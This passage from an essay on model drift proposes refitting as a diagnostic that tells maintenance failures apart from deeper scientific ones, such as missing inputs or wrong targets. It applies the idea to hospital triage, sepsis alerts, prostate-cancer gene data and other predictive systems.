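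The smallest bed errors are too low to be typical daily errors, although the paper defines them that way. As in the study of Perth's general emergency department, overpredictions and underpredictions probably partly cancelled out. The comparison between the two models is still informative because the researchers scored both the same way.

Maintenance works only if patterns last longer than it takes to learn about them. The children's hospital soon knows which patients it admitted, and its patients change over months or years. Efron's simulated genes are active for only 30 days at a time. If someone refitted the model every day but learned each subject's true group ten days late, a third of the genes active on a given day would have no labelled data from their current episode. With a 30-day delay, none of the active genes would have any, and refitting would be useless however often it was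 done.

### The case for a scientific problem

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a standard mathematical theory of learning that guarantees accuracy only on cases from the same distribution as the training data. Aaronson considers this restriction the theory's most serious drawback, and compares such learning to cramming for an exam by solving last year's problems. Science looks for explanations that can predict what would happen in situations unlike any yet observed, a quality the physicist David Deutsch calls "reach". Aaronson describes finding a mathematical theory of that kind of learning as an open problem.

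Many practical questions require a model to work under conditions different from those in its data. Efron quotes an example from the statistician David Cox, who asked what would happen to the number of cancer cases in the United States if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. A model could predict cancer perfectly under current practice and still answer this question wrongly, because the question is about a different practice.

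On the scientific view, a failure on new data is evidence about what the model learned, and retraining may destroy that evidence. The model may have missed the pattern that holds across datasets. Liao and colleagues describe classifiers that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but often relied on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance dropped by more than 20% on the remaining patients, who mattered most. Training on more X-rays from the same hospitals would probably not have fixed this, because those images would have contained drains too.

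The target may also be wrong, as it was when billing records were used as a proxy for sepsis. The inputs may lack necessary information. Raji and colleagues describe IBM's work with the cancer centre MD Anderson, where the software could not reliably extract the timing of treatments from doctors' fragmented notes. Finally, the outcome may be largely unpredictable from anything people could record beforehand, as layoffs may have been in the Fragile Families Challenge. These explanations call for different responses, and a falling score doesn't show which one is correct.

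### Refitting as a diagnostic

*External Validity*, an undated blog post, suggests a way to tell some of these cases apart. Retraining helps when the relation between inputs and outcome has shifted but the inputs still contain enough information. For example, a sharper camera changes how pixel values relate to the presence of a hot dog, but the hot dog is still in the picture. Retraining doesn't help when the target is a poor stand-in for what users want, or when a change in the world destroys the relation between inputs and outcome. The post claims that retraining works only in a minority of cases, but gives no count.

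The diagnostic is to fit the same kind of model again on recent data, with the same inputs and the same target, and then test both versions on recent cases that neither has seen. In the notation used earlier, A(t,u) is the score at time u of a model trained at time t. The share of the loss that refitting recovers is

$$R = \frac{A(u,u) - A(t,u)}{A(t,t) - A(t,u)}.$$

R is 1 if the new model does as well as the old one originally did, and 0 if it does no better than the old one does now. The Yearbook model fell from 99% to 77%, and retrained models reached about 86%, so R is about 0.4.

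| Result | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting recovers most of the loss | The inputs are still informative | Keep refitting |
| Little recovery, but each kind of case is as easy as before | Hard cases have become more common | Report accuracy for each kind of case |
| Little recovery until someone adds an input | Information was missing | Collect the new measurement |
| Good score on the recorded outcome, poor score on the outcome users want | The target is wrong | Choose a new target |
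| Nothing helps | The outcome may be unpredictable | Narrow or withdraw the claim |

The hypothetical referral clinic, where borderline moles were more common, illustrates the second row. If the old classifier was already as good as photographs allow, refitting can't raise its accuracy there above 80%. Its developers should then either stop advertising 90% accuracy for every clinic or find a measurement that separates borderline moles better than photographs do.

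Refitting alone can't detect a wrong target, such as recorded crime, because the same wrong labels appear in the training and test data. To detect one, developers need at least a sample of cases with the outcome users care about. The last row is the least certain because failed attempts can't prove that an outcome is unpredictable, and one useful new input would show that it was partly predictable.

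### Applying it to triage, sepsis and prostate cancer

Emergency triage is the clearest case. At the children's hospital, the AUROC of the model that wasn't refitted fell by 0.053 between 2019 and 2024. The refitted model's AUROC was 0.039 higher by the end, so R is about 0.74. Refitting also reversed all of the increase in bed error. At Perth's general emergency department, AUROC didn't fall, so R has to be calculated from calibration error instead. It is 0.6 for the model refitted every six months, which is probably too low because the starting error was measured on the data used to build the model.

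The general-hospital study is close to a controlled test, because Williams and colleagues kept the type of model, its inputs and its settings fixed. Both hospitals' results suggest that drift is a maintenance problem, but they don't explain why the general hospital's bed error kept rising despite refitting. The refitted models may have given old records too much weight, as the researchers suspected, or triage notes may have lacked information about something that increasingly affected admissions. Refitting on recent years alone would help distinguish these explanations.

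The published evidence doesn't show whether Epic's sepsis model failed because of its old weights or its target, because too much changed at once between the two versions. To separate these causes, researchers could refit the original regression twice on one hospital's recent records, first with the billing definition of sepsis and then with a clinical one. They would score both refits on clinical sepsis, counting only predictions made before doctors acted. If both improved equally on the original model, the old weights were probably the problem, but if only the second improved, it was probably the target.

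Without the timing rule, a refitted model could appear to recover by using antibiotic orders as a sign that doctors already suspected sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital using the second version validate it locally and find ways to silence some alerts. The second version's many false alarms may come from missing information or from the difficulty of predicting an uncommon condition.

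Efron's prostate data pass the test, but the result is hard to interpret. Efron didn't train a forest only on the men with high ID numbers, but each random split put about half of those men in the training set. The average error was 3.7%, or just under two of the 51 test men. Even if every mistake had been on a man with a high ID number, the error for that group would have been about 7%, far below the 24% from the split by ID number. Gene activity therefore contained enough information to classify these men once the forest had been trained on others like them.

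This would make the failure a maintenance problem, but Efron would still worry about recommending the forest to a friend concerned about prostate cancer, because the friend would arrive after the study ended. The clinic might need recent samples from men with known diagnoses before it could rely on the forest, and new samples after every change in the laboratory.

Recovery also doesn't show that the forest learned about cancer, because a refitted forest could have learned any difference in how the laboratory handled samples from patients and healthy men. There is no direct evidence of such a difference, but one main pattern in gene activity rose with ID number only among the healthy men.

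A method that relies on a few strong genes might have held up better over time. Efron tried one, the lasso, which shrinks the weights of most inputs to zero. On the random test set of 51 men, the lasso made 13 errors and the forest made one. Efron doesn't report how the lasso did on the split by ID number, so we can't tell whether giving up accuracy would have made the model more durable.

### When a model recovers every time

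Efron's simulated study, in which every pattern is temporary, shows the main limit of the diagnostic. A forest refitted each day with prompt labels would usually have been trained on the beginning of the episodes under way, so it should do better than guessing. Refitting could keep restoring its accuracy for years. But two months later, none of the genes that indicate treatment today would still do so, and today's forest would no longer work.

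A record of successful refits supports the claim that refitting at this interval has produced models whose error stayed within a certain range. At the children's hospital, the weekly model's average error ranged from 1.3 to 5.0 beds across 20 quarters, including the pandemic. That is a reasonable basis for planning the next quarter, but it assumes that future changes will be no faster or stranger than past ones, and refitting can't test that assumption.

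To support a claim about the model itself, researchers have to leave it unchanged and test it on data that differ from the training data in the same way as the data it will be used on. Efron gives the example of a brightness model for exploding stars. Astronomers want to apply it to stars much farther away than those in the training data, so the most distant stars available make the best test set.

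Researchers can also check whether a new study finds the same relations. In the newborn data, Efron fitted the same regression to 812 babies from one year and 246 from the next. The six inputs that were statistically significant in the first year all had weights of the same sign in the second. The sizes of the weights were less stable, and the weight on the Apgar score, a quick rating of a newborn's condition, fell by about half. The second year's sample was small, so some of this change is noise. The matching signs are modest evidence that the relations last, a kind of evidence that a refitted forest's accuracy can't provide.

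A failed refit can also be misleading. Recent data may be too scarce, so a fair comparison trains both models on the same amount of data. The newest data are also not always the best. In Hong Kong, Zhao and colleagues got slightly better results from 2013 data than from 2017 data. Even when retraining helps a model recover, the model may still not be good. Rahman and Tabassum got their best loan model by retraining yearly, but its average AUROC was only 0.661.

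### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If a hospital mistakes a maintenance problem for a scientific one, it may abandon a useful tool or wait years for a better theory. The children's hospital could have looked at the unmodified model's 2024 results, concluded that triage data can't predict admissions, and given up a forecast that five minutes of computing could restore.

The opposite mistake, treating a scientific problem as an engineering one, can last longer because each refit makes the problem look solved. The organization keeps paying for labels and updates without fixing the real fault, such as a missing measurement or a wrong target. Raji and colleagues report that MD Anderson cancelled its work with IBM after spending $62 million without results. They attribute the failure partly to the state of American health records, which more engineering on the model could not have fixed.

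A system's errors often harm people other than those who run it. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud. One man it accused had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Updating such a system later does not help the people it has already harmed.

Where labels arrive quickly, refitting usually takes little enough effort to try first. If errors can seriously harm people, the organization should restrict the model's use until it knows whether refitting worked. A company whose product works only with regular local retraining shouldn't sell it as one that works anywhere. Raji and colleagues note that the U.S. Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without showing that the seller intended to deceive.
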